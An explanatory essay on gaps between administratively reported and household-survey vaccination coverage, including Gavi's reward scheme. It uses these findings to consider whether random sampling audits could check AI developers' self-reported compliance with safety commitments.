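# Independent sampling audits and self-reported compliance with AI safety commitments

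## What is the difference between reported compliance and sampled compliance?

Reported compliance, or self-report, is what an organisation says about its own record of keeping a promise. Sampled compliance is what an outsider finds by examining randomly chosen cases. The two can differ widely. Childhood vaccination offers decades of comparisons, because governments report how many children their clinics have reached while survey teams visit homes and ask. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now promise to test and secure their most capable models, and mostly only the developers report whether they have done so. It is unclear whether the checks that work on a vaccination programme would also work on an AI developer.

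Nigeria's vaccination figures show how far self-reports can differ from a sample. For 2022, its health services reported enough third doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine to cover 85% of the country's infants. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Survey, a large household survey, later collected data on 5,121 children from the matching birth cohort, and 53% had received that dose. Both figures appear in the World Health Organization and UNICEF's *Nigeria* (2026), part of a yearly comparison of each country's reports with its surveys. The third dose, called DTP3, is the usual measure of how well routine vaccination works because a family has to reach a clinic three times to get it.

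Countries also submit an "official" figure, their judgement of the most likely coverage. Nigeria's for 2022 was 57%, which drew on an earlier survey, so even the government did not treat the 85% as its best estimate. A gap between reported and sampled figures may therefore come from correctly adding up inaccurate records, without anyone having lied.

### The reported figure

The 85% is an example of administrative coverage, which is a fraction:

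administrative coverage = doses that health services report giving ÷ estimated number of children who should have had them

*Measuring Coverage in MNCH* (Cutts, Izurieta and Rhoda, 2013) describes how clinics produce the top number, the count of vaccinations. A health worker records each vaccination in the clinic's register or on a tally sheet, and again on a card that the mother keeps. Once a month, the clinic's staff add up their sheets by hand and send the total to the level above. Officials usually estimate the bottom number, the target population, by applying a growth rate to the last census. A birth register would be a better source where it is complete, but *Addressing the challenges of estimating the target population* notes that 14% of Kenyan children born in 2021 were not registered.

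Either number can be wrong. Suppose a district really has 1,000 infants and its clinics really gave 700 of them DTP3, so that true coverage is 70%. With these invented figures, the reported percentage moves as follows:

| What goes wrong | Doses reported | Target population used | Administrative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Clinics also count 100 older children | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
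| Private clinics fail to report 100 doses | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| An old census yields too few infants | 700 | 800 | 88% |
| Older children counted, and too few infants | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Far too few infants | 700 | 600 | 117% |
| 140 doses too many, and 200 infants too many | 840 | 1,200 | 70% |

In general, if the reported doses are *a* times the true number and the target population figure is *b* times the true number, then administrative coverage equals true coverage multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the last row, *a* and *b* are both 1.2, so the errors cancel and the percentage is correct. A plausible percentage is therefore weak evidence that the doses and the population were counted correctly.

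A reported figure above 100% is at least easy to recognise as wrong. Tanzania's administrative DTP3 coverage for 2023 was 120%, against 83% in a survey. According to WHO and UNICEF's *United Republic of Tanzania* (2026), the programme was also giving catch-up vaccinations to children up to age five that year, and the reported doses may include some of these older children. The following year, the country counted children up to five in both the numerator and the denominator and raised its target population by more than 40%. Reported coverage fell to 96%.

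Errors in the denominator, the number of children due for vaccination, are harder to detect from reports alone. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held its last census in 1984, and its vaccination programme has projected the population forward from year to year. Mulumba, Mboussou and colleagues (2026) report in *Conference Report on the 2025 Annual Review of the Essential Programme* that when officials recounted the children of Kinshasa in early 2025, the number of surviving infants in the typical health zone was 38% higher than the year before. A zone that had reported 100% coverage would have reported about 72% if it had divided the same number of doses by the new target.

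### The surveyed figure

Survey coverage is the share of children in a random sample of households who are vaccinated. To draw the sample, the survey's designers need a sampling frame, which is a list of all the cases that could be selected. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, they pick census areas at random, list every household in them, then pick households at random from the lists. Interviewers ask to see the child's vaccination card, and if there is no card, they ask the mother which vaccinations she remembers. Cutts, Claquin and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring vaccination coverage*, define a probability sample as one in which each person has a known, non-zero chance of being selected.

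The survey avoids both weaknesses of the administrative figure. Its numerator and denominator come from the same children, so it does not rely on the clinics' totals or the projected population. The ministry also does not choose whom the interviewers visit.

Surveys also have errors, some of them large. In the Nigerian survey, interviewers saw a written record for only half of the children. About 84% of the children with a record had the third dose listed. For the rest, interviewers relied on caregivers' memory, and only about 22% were reported to have had it. Some of that difference may be real, since families who keep cards may also be more likely to return to the clinic, and some may be due to caregivers forgetting doses. WHO and UNICEF allowed for faulty recall and estimated coverage at 55%.

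A survey that disagrees with the reported figure also doesn't show what caused the gap. In the Nigerian state of Sokoto, administrative coverage for a combined vaccine that includes DTP was 69% in a year when a survey put it at 3%. *Comparison of Micro-Census Results for Magarya Ward, Wurno Local Government Area* gives both figures but leaves open whether too many doses were recorded, too few children were counted in the target population, or both. Finding out requires checking the clinics' registers or counting the children.

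### What AI developers promise

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer, voluntary or required by law, to do something about risk. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a common set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains different kinds of promises. The companies promise to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They promise to invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the limits they have set.

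They also promised to publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The developer writes its own framework and can revise it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its framework on a given day would first have to establish which version was in force.

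Under the Seoul text, the companies themselves report whether they kept their promises. They agree to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply with that clause by saying so.

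The wording of a promise matters as much as who judges whether it was kept. Whether a child had the third dose is a yes-or-no question, but almost any spending would satisfy a promise to "invest in cybersecurity". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers and finds their commitments vague enough that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. No sampling method can fix this, because an auditor cannot count the cases in which a developer kept a promise until someone has defined what counts as keeping it.

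### Four kinds of check

Checks on a self-report differ mainly in what the outsider gets to look at.

The easiest way to check compliance is to read what a company has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only companies' own publications to score sixteen of them on promises they had made to the US government. A company earned a point where the researchers found a document good enough to show that it had done what it promised, and a zero otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that a company that keeps a promise but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that did nothing. A false but well-documented claim would also earn a point. For a similar check on vaccination data, *Assessing the quality and accuracy of national immunization program reported target population* (Stashko, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues,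 2019) lists nine warning signs to look for in the target populations that countries report. These can expose figures that are inconsistent with each other, but not figures that are consistent and wrong.

An outsider may instead read documents that the company supplies in confidence, such as test results or security policies. These can reveal more than public documents, but the company still chooses which ones to supply. Reading what a company has written or chosen to hand over is document review, whether the documents are public or confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and they grade audits on four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. They place the best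 current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

A recount checks a reported total against the raw records. In a clinic, the outsider recounts the doses in the register. If the clinic reported 500 and the register contains 400, the verification factor, which is the doses found divided by the doses reported, is 0.80. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be counting the test runs in the company's logs to check a published claim of 500 tests. A recount catches bad arithmetic and invented totals, but it misses doses that a nurse recorded and never gave. It also doesn't check the size of the target population, so a clinic can have a verification factor of 1.0 and still report coverage far above the truth.

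In a sampling audit, an outsider draws cases at random from a complete list and examines each one directly. A household survey, for example, is a sampling audit of a vaccination programme. For an AI developer, the list could be every model version released in a year. The auditor would draw some at random and establish whether each had undergone the promised test before release, perhaps by running the test again. The company must not control the list or the draw. If it picks the cases, the audit amounts to a document review, because the auditor sees only what the company selected. If the list leaves out models that nobody tested, the auditor cannot draw them, and a developer that repeatedly broke its promise can still get a clean result.

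### How the two fields might correspond

The parts of a vaccination system can be lined up with those of an AI developer:

| Vaccination | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Clinic's monthly report | Published statement that the company tested or secured a model |
| Clinic register | Internal test logs and access records |
| Target population | Every occasion on which the promise applied: each model, each release, each person with access to the weights |
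| Household survey | An outsider's random draw from those occasions |
| Funder who acts on reported coverage | Governments, investors, insurers and customers who act on the company's statements |

This parallel is a hypothesis to test. Few writers seem to have drawn it explicitly; Brundage and colleagues look for precedents in consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The parallel could fail in several places.

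The most obvious difference is the target population. A census team can go out and count babies the health ministry doesn't know about, as happened in Kinshasa. An AI developer may be the only party that knows how many models it has trained, or which of them run only inside the company. An outsider would then have to get the denominator from the organisation under audit.

Each vaccination is recorded both at the clinic and on a card kept at home, and the survey works largely because the mother holds the card. When a developer runs a safety test on its own model and its own machines, nobody else holds a second record of the test unless an outside tester took part.

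The funder's role has only a loose parallel in AI. Cutts and colleagues point out that eligibility for some kinds of aid depends partly on coverage figures, which gives governments a reason to inflate them. Nobody pays AI developers a set sum for each test they report, so they would have to have other reasons to overstate compliance, such as reputation, sales or the wish to avoid regulation.

A survey of 5,121 children can miss a few without much effect on the result, because each child counts equally. Missing one AI model in an audit could matter much more, because a developer may release only a few major models in a year, and one released without its tests could do more damage than all the others combined.

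## How far did reported vaccination coverage exceed survey estimates?

Nigeria's gap of 32 percentage points was wide, but close to the norm for poorer countries. In *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, Dolan and MacNeil (2017) compared 71 national household surveys with the administrative figures for the same children, who were infants between 2009 and 2013. The median gap for DTP3 was 27 points, and four other vaccines had similar gaps. Gaps varied more by income than by vaccine. Across the five vaccines, median gaps ranged from 27 to 34 points in low-income countries and from 8 to 15 points in upper-middle-income countries.

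The figure of 27 points may be too high. Dolan and MacNeil used only coverage that interviewers had verified from a vaccination card, and a survey that treats children without cards as unvaccinated underestimates coverage. In the Nigerian survey, interviewers saw records for only half of the children. Counting only written records would have lowered the coverage estimate from 53% to about 42% and widened the gap from 32 points to 43.

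### Comparisons from the 1980s to the 2000s

Official figures had been overstated on this scale before. *Validity of reported vaccination coverage in 45 countries* (Murray, Shengelia and colleagues, 2003) compared official DTP3 figures with Demographic and Health Surveys from 1990 to 2000. It counted only valid doses, those that followed WHO's recommended schedule. *Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage* (Crabb) explains that a child should be at least six weeks old at the first dose, with at least four weeks before each of the other two. A mother may remember that her child had three injections, but the exact dates are usually only on the vaccination card. For children without a card, the study used a statistical model to predict the chance of valid vaccination, correcting for differences between children with and without written records.

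Valid coverage in the 45 countries ranged from 11% to 77%. According to Crabb, more than half of the official figures were at least 20% higher than the survey estimates. Some of this gap arose because clinics and researchers counted different doses. A clinic would report a dose given to a five-week-old baby, for example, but the researchers excluded it, so even a country with perfect records could have appeared to over-report.

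Murray and colleagues also found that the gap was larger where reported coverage was higher. Random error would produce some of this pattern even if nobody exaggerated, because countries whose errors happen to run upwards tend to have both high reports and large gaps. More worryingly, changes in reported coverage did not correlate with changes in surveyed coverage. The reports were therefore a poor guide even to the trend, which a country's figures would still have shown if it had over-reported by, say, 20 points every year.

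Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, extended the comparison to 193 countries and the years 1986 to 2006. They wanted to know, among other things, whether paying governments for each additional vaccinated child encouraged over-reporting. Most countries have a survey only every few years, so the researchers had to estimate coverage for the years in between. They started with the surveys' records of individual children, then added published results from other surveys and some administrative data. They then estimated each country's trend with a regression that uses data from earlier and later years and accounts for how distant those years are.

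| Year | Survey-based DTP3 coverage, worldwide | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 59% | 51–65% |
| 1990 | 65% | 60–68% |
| 2000 | 70% | 65–74% |
| 2006 | 74% | 70–77% |

Between 1999 and 2006, officially reported vaccination coverage worldwide rose from 81% to 90%, while the survey-based figure rose from 69% to 74%, so the gap widened from 12 to 16 points. Some countries had much larger gaps. Niger and Mali reported coverage of almost 100%, but Lim and colleagues put the survey figure closer to 50%. The gaps were also especially wide in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Liberia and Pakistan. The survey-based series includes some administrative data, so it is not fully independent of the official one. If anything, this probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

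### Ethiopia since 1999

In Ethiopia, the size of the gap has depended heavily on the survey used. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) compiled eight surveys covering 1999 to 2017. The table adds two later surveys, from *Immunisation cover in Ethiopia* and the DHS Program, which runs the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). The administrative figures for 2021 and 2023 come from WHO and UNICEF's *Ethiopia* (2026). In the table, "Immunisation" marks a survey devoted to vaccination.

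| Year of vaccination | Type of survey | Children in sample | Survey DTP3 | Administrative DTP3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | DHS | 2,143 | 21% | 40% | +19 |
| 2000 | Immunisation | 3,564 | 56% | 42% | −14 |
| 2004 | DHS | 1,877 | 32% | 66% | +34 |
| 2005 | Immunisation | 6,903 | 66% | 69% | +3 |
| 2010 | DHS | 1,927 | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| 2011 | Immunisation | 3,762 | 60% | 87% | +27 |
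| 2015 | DHS | 2,004 | 53% | 96% | +43 |
| 2017 | DHS | 1,028 | 61% | 96% | +35 |
| 2021 | Immunisation | 5,939 | 65% | 93% | +28 |
| 2023 | DHS | 2,325 | 40% | 100% | +60 |

The reported figure was higher in nine of the ten comparisons, but the surveys also disagree with each other. Three times, an immunisation survey conducted a year after a DHS gave a figure 24 to 35 points higher. Ethiopia's actual coverage can't have risen that much within a year on three separate occasions. Random sampling error can't explain the differences either, since the published standard errors are only 1.3 to 2.5 points, which normally puts a survey within about 5 points of the figure it would get from interviewing everyone.

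In each of the three pairs of surveys, the immunisation survey found written records for far more of the children, while the DHS relied more on mothers' memories, which can miss doses. But the 2001 and 2006 immunisation surveys did not use probability samples, so some households may have had no chance of selection.

WHO and UNICEF, which publish their own estimate of each country's coverage, changed their view of Ethiopia's reports with each new survey. After the 2001 immunisation survey, they assumed that the reports were 14 points too low. The next DHS gave a figure of 32% for 2004, less than half the figure clinics had reported. A further immunisation survey almost matched the reported figure for 2005, and WHO and UNICEF decided that the reports were now reliable. For six years they accepted the rising reported figures as true coverage, until the 2011 DHS gave an estimate 50 points lower.

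The 2012 survey is the best of the three early immunisation surveys for judging the size of the gap. Its designers listed the households and chose from them at random, and its interviewers also searched clinic registers for the records of children without vaccination cards. They found written records for 63% of the children. The survey estimated 2011 coverage at 60%, 27 points below the reported figure. This gap is the same as the median in Dolan and MacNeil's comparison. Interviewers relied on mothers' memories for more than a third of the children, so the true gap may have been smaller.

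The newest DHS figure, 40% for 2023, also depends heavily on families' memory. Interviewers saw a card for 877 of the 2,325 children, and 82% of those children had received the third dose. Coverage was 18% among children whose families had lost the card or couldn't show it, and 12% among those who had never had one. Some of these families had probably forgotten doses. Even if children without cards had the same coverage as children with them, national coverage would be 82%, well below the 100% that clinics reported.

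The Ethiopian government no longer treats the clinics' totals as its best estimate. With support from WHO and UNICEF, it has revised its official figures from 2018 onward and now puts coverage for 2023 at 75%. The Ethiopian Public Health Institute's *Routine Facility Data as a Reliable Tool* (2025) gives similar figures, 70% to 72%, and describes them as matching national survey data. Those figures are close to some earlier survey estimates but more than 30 points above the latest DHS estimate. The administrative figure has kept rising, to 104% in 2024 and 110% in 2025.

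### What recounts found in the clinics

Recounting doses in clinic records checks the reported number of doses separately from the target population. Between 2001 and 2005, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, commissioned data quality audits that compared reported DTP3 doses with clinic records. Pond and colleagues cite an analysis of these audits in which 20 of 47 countries, including Ethiopia, had a verification factor of 0.80 or less, meaning that auditors found records for no more than 80% of the reported doses.

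The number of countries is uncertain. *Assessment of immunization data quality of routine reports in Ho municipality*, a study from Ghana, cites what appears to be the same analysis but gives the total as 41 countries, with almost half below 0.80. Twenty countries would be 43% of 47 or 49% of 41, so the conclusion is much the same either way. The Ghanaian study also cites an assessment in which clinics' monthly reports agreed with their tally sheets only 31% of the time in Kenya and 38% in Ghana.

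A missing record doesn't prove that a clinic invented the dose, because registers also get lost. But if auditors count only the doses they find in the records, a verification factor of 0.80 would reduce reported coverage of 100% to 80%. That 20-point correction would close only two fifths of a gap like the one in Niger or Mali, where surveys put coverage near 50%.

In Ethiopia, a recount explained little of the gap between reported coverage and the survey estimate for 2014. For 2013, a verification factor of 0.88 lowered administrative coverage from 82% to an official 72%. For 2014, a factor of 0.97 lowered it from 87% to 84%. The 2016 DHS estimated coverage at 53%, which WHO and UNICEF apply to infants of 2014, though Pond and colleagues apply it to those of 2015. Using the WHO and UNICEF match, the recount accounted for only 3 of the 34 percentage points between report and survey. The rest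 came from errors that a recount can't catch, or from the survey itself.

### Where the figures agreed, or the report was lower

Large gaps are common but far from universal. Pond and colleagues reviewed WHO data for 173 countries and found that administrative figures were at least 20 percentage points too high in a third or more of the countries with lower coverage, including five of the ten countries with the most under-vaccinated children. Direct comparisons with the latest household surveys in 103 countries gave similar results. Where coverage was 90% or more, the reports generally agreed with surveys and other evidence. Such countries also have less room to over-report, since a country with 90% coverage can overstate it by only 10 points before the reported figure passes 100%.

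The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, gave more mixed results. Gallagher, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine coverage achievements in low and middle-income countries 2007–2016*, collected figures mainly from pilot projects, which often covered only one or two districts and usually vaccinated girls at school. Eight countries had both an administrative figure and a survey:

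| Administrative figure compared with survey | Countries |
|---|---|
| 5–17% higher | 3 |
| Within 1% | 3 |
| 6–7% lower | 2 |

The same study gives medians for all the projects: 90% for 42 administrative estimates and 79% for 17 surveys. The medians suggest over-reporting of 11 percentage points, but they mostly describe different projects. The eight matched pairs are a fairer test, although they are too few to establish a typical gap. Both the count of doses and the count of girls were difficult to get right. Health workers sometimes vaccinated girls outside the target age, which raised the number of doses, and officials planning the projects missed girls at unregistered schools.

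Official reports of COVID-19 vaccination appear to have understated coverage instead. Markhof and colleagues compared official records from 36 low- and middle-income countries with repeated telephone surveys, and the surveys gave higher coverage. The surveys could also have overstated coverage, since people with telephones may have been more likely to get vaccinated and respondents may have claimed doses they never had.

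Gaps also vary widely between countries within a single kind of programme. *How well do coverage surveys and programmatically reported mass drug administration coverage match?* covers 214 campaigns in 15 countries that gave out medicines for diseases such as river blindness and trachoma. The median difference between reported and surveyed coverage, in either direction, was 3 percentage points in one country and 27 in another. Some of the surveyed districts may have been chosen deliberately rather than at random, so the figures might not hold for whole countries.

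### Does the gap persist?

Bhatnagar, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India*, reviewed reports and surveys from 17 Indian states for 1999 to 2013. Where a survey differed from the report by more than 10 percentage points, they used the survey. Of their 253 DTP3 estimates, 139 rested on surveys alone and only 25 on administrative data. The state of Chhattisgarh had reported 120% coverage for children born in 2005. But the differences between sources tended to shrink over the period, which the researchers tentatively attribute to electronic reporting and efforts to improve the data.

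Progress elsewhere has been slower. In 2017, 47% of Gavi-supported countries reported coverage within 10 percentage points of a survey estimate, short of Gavi's target of 53% by 2020. A later Gavi summary describes the difference between administrative and survey figures as stable since 2017. Impossible totals also remain common in vaccination campaigns. *Insights from 25 Years of Measles and Measles–Rubella Vaccination Campaigns* found that 107 of 323 African campaigns between 2001 and 2025 reported vaccinating more than 100% of the children they targeted.

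*The 2025 Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI) Managers Meeting in West Africa* (Bwaka, Nimpa and colleagues, 2026) compares administrative coverage in 2024 with WHO and UNICEF's estimates for 17 countries. The figures differed in 13 countries, by as much as 53 percentage points in Benin, and differed little or not at all in Algeria, The Gambia, Mauritania and Guinea-Bissau. WHO and UNICEF sometimes adopt a country's own figure when they have nothing better, so close agreement may mean only that nobody has tested that figure. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison with surveys.

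Adjusting the clinics' data can bring it much closer to the surveys. *Comparison results for similar year survey and DHIS-2 coverage for penta3*, a table from the research collaboration Countdown to 2030, covers the third dose of a combined vaccine that includes DTP. In 21 African countries, the median difference between adjusted clinic data and surveys was only 3 points. The researchers based the target population on the number of first doses instead of a census projection. If clinics overstate first and third doses by the same proportion, dividing third doses by first doses cancels the error. This may be why Benin's adjusted figure for 2022 was only 7 points above its survey.

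The agreement shows that corrected clinic data can be useful, even if the original reports were inaccurate. The agreement depends on which survey the researchers chose. For Ethiopia in 2024, the table compares an adjusted 77% with a survey figure of 73%, but the DHS Program's 2024–25 survey found 40%. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2023, the table compares an adjusted 77% with a survey figure of 67%. *Changes in full vaccination coverage* reports 46% from a 2023–24 household survey and cites an analysis of other surveys that put coverage at 58% in 2023. The adjusted Congolese figure could therefore be 10 to 31 points too high, depending on the survey.

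## Did paying for results cause the over-reporting?

Some governments had a financial reason to report more vaccinations. From 2000, Gavi's Immunisation Services Support offered them $20 for each additional child they reported as having received DTP3, which they could spend as they chose. According to Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the First Five Years of GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding* (2008), later payments depended on vaccinating more children and on good-quality data. Gavi checked the data with audits that recounted records at randomly chosen clinics.

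For the first two years, a country received "investment" payments based on how many additional children it aimed to reach. From the third year, it received rewards based on how many it reported reaching (Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues, *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, 2009).

"Additional" meant above the number in a baseline year, so some kinds of misreporting paid much better than others. Suppose a country really vaccinated 500,000 children in its baseline year and 530,000 in a later one. With these invented figures, the reward varies as follows:

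| What the country reports | Baseline year | Later year | Additional children | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | 500,000 | 530,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| 20% too many in both years | 600,000 | 636,000 | 36,000 | $720,000 |
| 6% too many in the later year only | 500,000 | 561,800 | 61,800 | $1,236,000 |
| 5% too few in the baseline year only | 475,000 | 530,000 | 55,000 | $1,100,000 |

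A country that had always overstated its count by a fifth would earn only a fifth more than it should, but one that started exaggerating slightly after it joined could double its reward. So if the payments encouraged over-reporting, the gap between reports and surveys should have widened after countries joined. A gap that was already wide in the baseline year is weak evidence about the effect of the payments.

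### Evidence from 51 countries

Lim and colleagues tested for this widening in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*. Up to 2006, the 51 countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out about $290 million, but at $20 a child the survey figures would have justified only about $150 million. Six countries overstated their increase fourfold, ten by more than double, and 23 by less than double, while eight understated it.

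These totals show that Gavi paid for more children than the surveys could find, but not that the payments caused the over-reporting. For that, the researchers used a regression that, in outline, explains each country's gap in each year:

gap this year = a share of last year's gap + effect of time in the scheme + country effect + calendar-year effect + error

The country effect absorbs anything that keeps one country's gap permanently wide, such as a chronic shortage of clinic staff. The calendar-year effect absorbs changes that affect every country at once. After accounting for both, gaps tended to widen as countries spent longer in the scheme, although the effect was statistically significant only in the sixth and seventh years.

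For the first countries to join, the sixth and seventh years came at the end of the data, when the researchers had few or no later surveys to help them estimate coverage in years without a survey. Roll-Hansen and colleagues, who reviewed the study for Norway's aid agency, point out that the method can miss a rapid rise in coverage after the last survey. A country that reported such a rise accurately would then seem to have exaggerated. Cambodia's coverage, for example, rose sharply between 1999 and 2001, and the model would not have detected the rise without the 2001 survey.

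The regression also can't separate the effect of the payments from the effects of other changes that began at about the same time in the same countries. A Center for Global Development commentary criticized the researchers for testing only one explanation for the gap, the Gavi scheme, and ignoring differences between the surveys.

Roll-Hansen and colleagues did not rerun the regression, but they judged the methods sound overall and the difference real. They noted that even WHO and UNICEF's estimates gave only 9.5 million additional children, 4.4 million fewer than the countries had reported. They objected mainly to the payment figures. Gavi paid for targets in the investment phase, so a country could not have gained from exaggerating its results. Counting those payments as overpayments therefore made the excess look larger than it was. They also objected to labelling individual countries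 as over-reporters on evidence that was too imprecise. Sudan, for example, reported 265,951 additional children, well within its survey-based interval, which ran from a decrease of about 204,000 to an increase of about 454,000.

Gavi's recounts gave little protection against overpayment. Lim and colleagues compared each country's verification factor with the ratio of its surveyed to its reported coverage. Countries with poor recounts tended to have smaller gaps between surveyed and reported coverage, the opposite of what we would expect if the audits had caught the problem. A country with tidy but inaccurate registers could pass the recount and collect the full reward.

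### Gavi's response

Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008. It defended its use of government reports, saying its board had chosen them because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen national data systems instead of building parallel ones. It also suggested that surveys gave lower figures because mothers forgot some vaccinations.

The following month, Gavi published its own estimate that it had overpaid eight countries by a total of $30–40 million. It found no problem for 35 of the 51 countries, because their reports were similar to WHO and UNICEF's estimates, they had received no rewards, or their figures fell within the study's margins of error. Three others had received about $1.5 million less than they would have under WHO and UNICEF's estimates.

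Gavi's lower figure is partly a fair correction, since it counts only rewards. But it also relies on estimates from WHO and UNICEF, which could not reveal overpayment where the agencies had adopted the reported figures, as they did for years in Ethiopia. The true excess is probably between $30 million and $140 million, but the evidence does not support a narrower range.

In March 2009, Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries. A team of outside experts had advised it to keep the scheme but to calculate rewards from WHO and UNICEF's estimates, and to base them on the proportion of children vaccinated as well as the number. Gavi stressed that nobody had found any misuse of funds in the seven countries, but how governments spent the money doesn't settle whether they had earned it. Lim and colleagues thought Gavi had still not addressed their main finding, according to Development Today's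 *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009). By 2014 the scheme was defunct, as Fan and McQueston noted in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014).

### Comparing a paid vaccine with an unpaid one

Gavi's rewards depended on DTP3 and no other vaccine, which allows a more direct test. If clinics over-report every vaccine because the census is old, the gap should grow for all of them. If officials exaggerate to earn money, it should grow most for DTP3. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, used this idea with African data, comparing DTP3 with a vaccine that earned no reward. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

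effect of payment = (change in the DTP3 gap) − (change in the other vaccine's gap)

Suppose the DTP3 gap grew from 15 to 24 points after payments began, while the other vaccine's gap grew from 15 to 19. Something that affected both vaccines would account for 4 points of the 9-point increase in the DTP3 gap, and the payments would be a plausible explanation for the other 5.

Sandefur and Glassman concluded that governments had misreported to a foreign donor. They put the effect at a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. That distortion is small compared with the median gap of 27 points that Dolan and MacNeil found in their 71 surveys. The two figures cover different countries and years, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, but an effect of this size could not account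 for most of a typical gap.

The estimate could also be wrong in either direction. It would be too low if staff who exaggerated DTP3 coverage also exaggerated coverage of the other vaccine, perhaps to keep the figures consistent. It would be too high if the rewards led officials to chase missing DTP3 reports more diligently than other missing reports, which would raise reported coverage without any false entries.

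The same researchers found a larger effect in African schools. The gap between official and surveyed enrolment was 2.4 percentage points before governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil, and it grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Sandefur and Glassman argue that in this case the schools misled the government. Together, the vaccination and school results suggest that paying according to a count can inflate the count, regardless of who does the counting.

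Dolan and MacNeil set out to test whether DTP3 figures were more inflated than those for other vaccines, partly because of the earlier Gavi rewards. They were not:

| Vaccine | Median gap between administrative and survey coverage |
|---|---|
| BCG, against tuberculosis | 26 points |
| DTP3 | 27 points |
| Measles, first dose | 30 points |

Gaps were wider in countries eligible for Gavi's support than in other countries, but by a similar amount for every vaccine. That pattern is easier to explain by poverty and weak record-keeping than by a reward for DTP3 alone.

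This comparison is good evidence that payments for DTP3 don't explain most of the gap, but weaker evidence on whether they had any effect. The children were infants between 2009 and 2013, after Gavi had suspended the scheme once and its advisers had recommended a different basis for rewards. Dolan and MacNeil also grouped countries by eligibility for Gavi's support in 2015, which is a poor guide to which countries were earning rewards several years earlier. And they had no figures from before the payments began. If DTP3 had been the most accurately reported vaccine before then and the payments had inflated its reported coverage, the gaps could have ended up equal.

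Sandefur and Glassman's result is therefore compatible with Dolan and MacNeil's. The payments may have added a few percentage points to reported DTP3 coverage in the early 2000s, on top of much larger errors that affected every vaccine.

### Gaps before and after the scheme

The history also suggests that the payments were at most a partial cause. Official figures were already well above survey estimates in the 1990s, before Gavi existed. Lim and colleagues also found substantial gaps during the Universal Childhood Immunisation campaign of the 1980s. That campaign set coverage targets, which can encourage exaggeration even when no money depends on them.

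The bias in official figures also persisted after Gavi's scheme ended. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* compares governments' own estimates with those of WHO and UNICEF. In 1999, the average difference in low-income countries was less than one percentage point, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. By 2017, governments in those countries were overestimating coverage by 6 points on average. The analysts don't know why. WHO and UNICEF may have become stricter, in which case the governments' figures may not have become less accurate.

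### Did the money vaccinate more children?

The aid may still have increased vaccination despite the over-reporting. Even by the survey figures, the countries in the scheme vaccinated 7.4 million additional children, though some of that increase would probably have happened anyway. An early study, *Effect of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation* (2006), found that spending under the scheme raised DTP3 coverage in countries where it had started at 65% or less, but not where it had started higher. But the study relied on governments' reports and on WHO and UNICEF's estimates, so over-reporting could have produced some of the apparent gain.

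Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, addressed this problem by repeating their analysis with household surveys. They compared 51 countries eligible for Gavi's support with 37 somewhat richer, ineligible ones to measure how much more coverage rose in the eligible group after 2000. This comparison is only fair if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had in the years before Gavi began.

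| Vaccine | Gain using WHO and UNICEF estimates | Gain using household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| DTP | 12.0 points (95% interval 6.6–17.5) | 8.2 points (2.5–14.0) |
| Measles | 8.8 points (3.6–14.0) | 11.2 points (5.2–17.2) |

The gains therefore do not depend on governments' reports. The DTP gain is smaller in the surveys and the measles gain is larger, as one would expect if the rewards had inflated DTP reports. But the intervals overlap so widely that chance could easily explain the difference.

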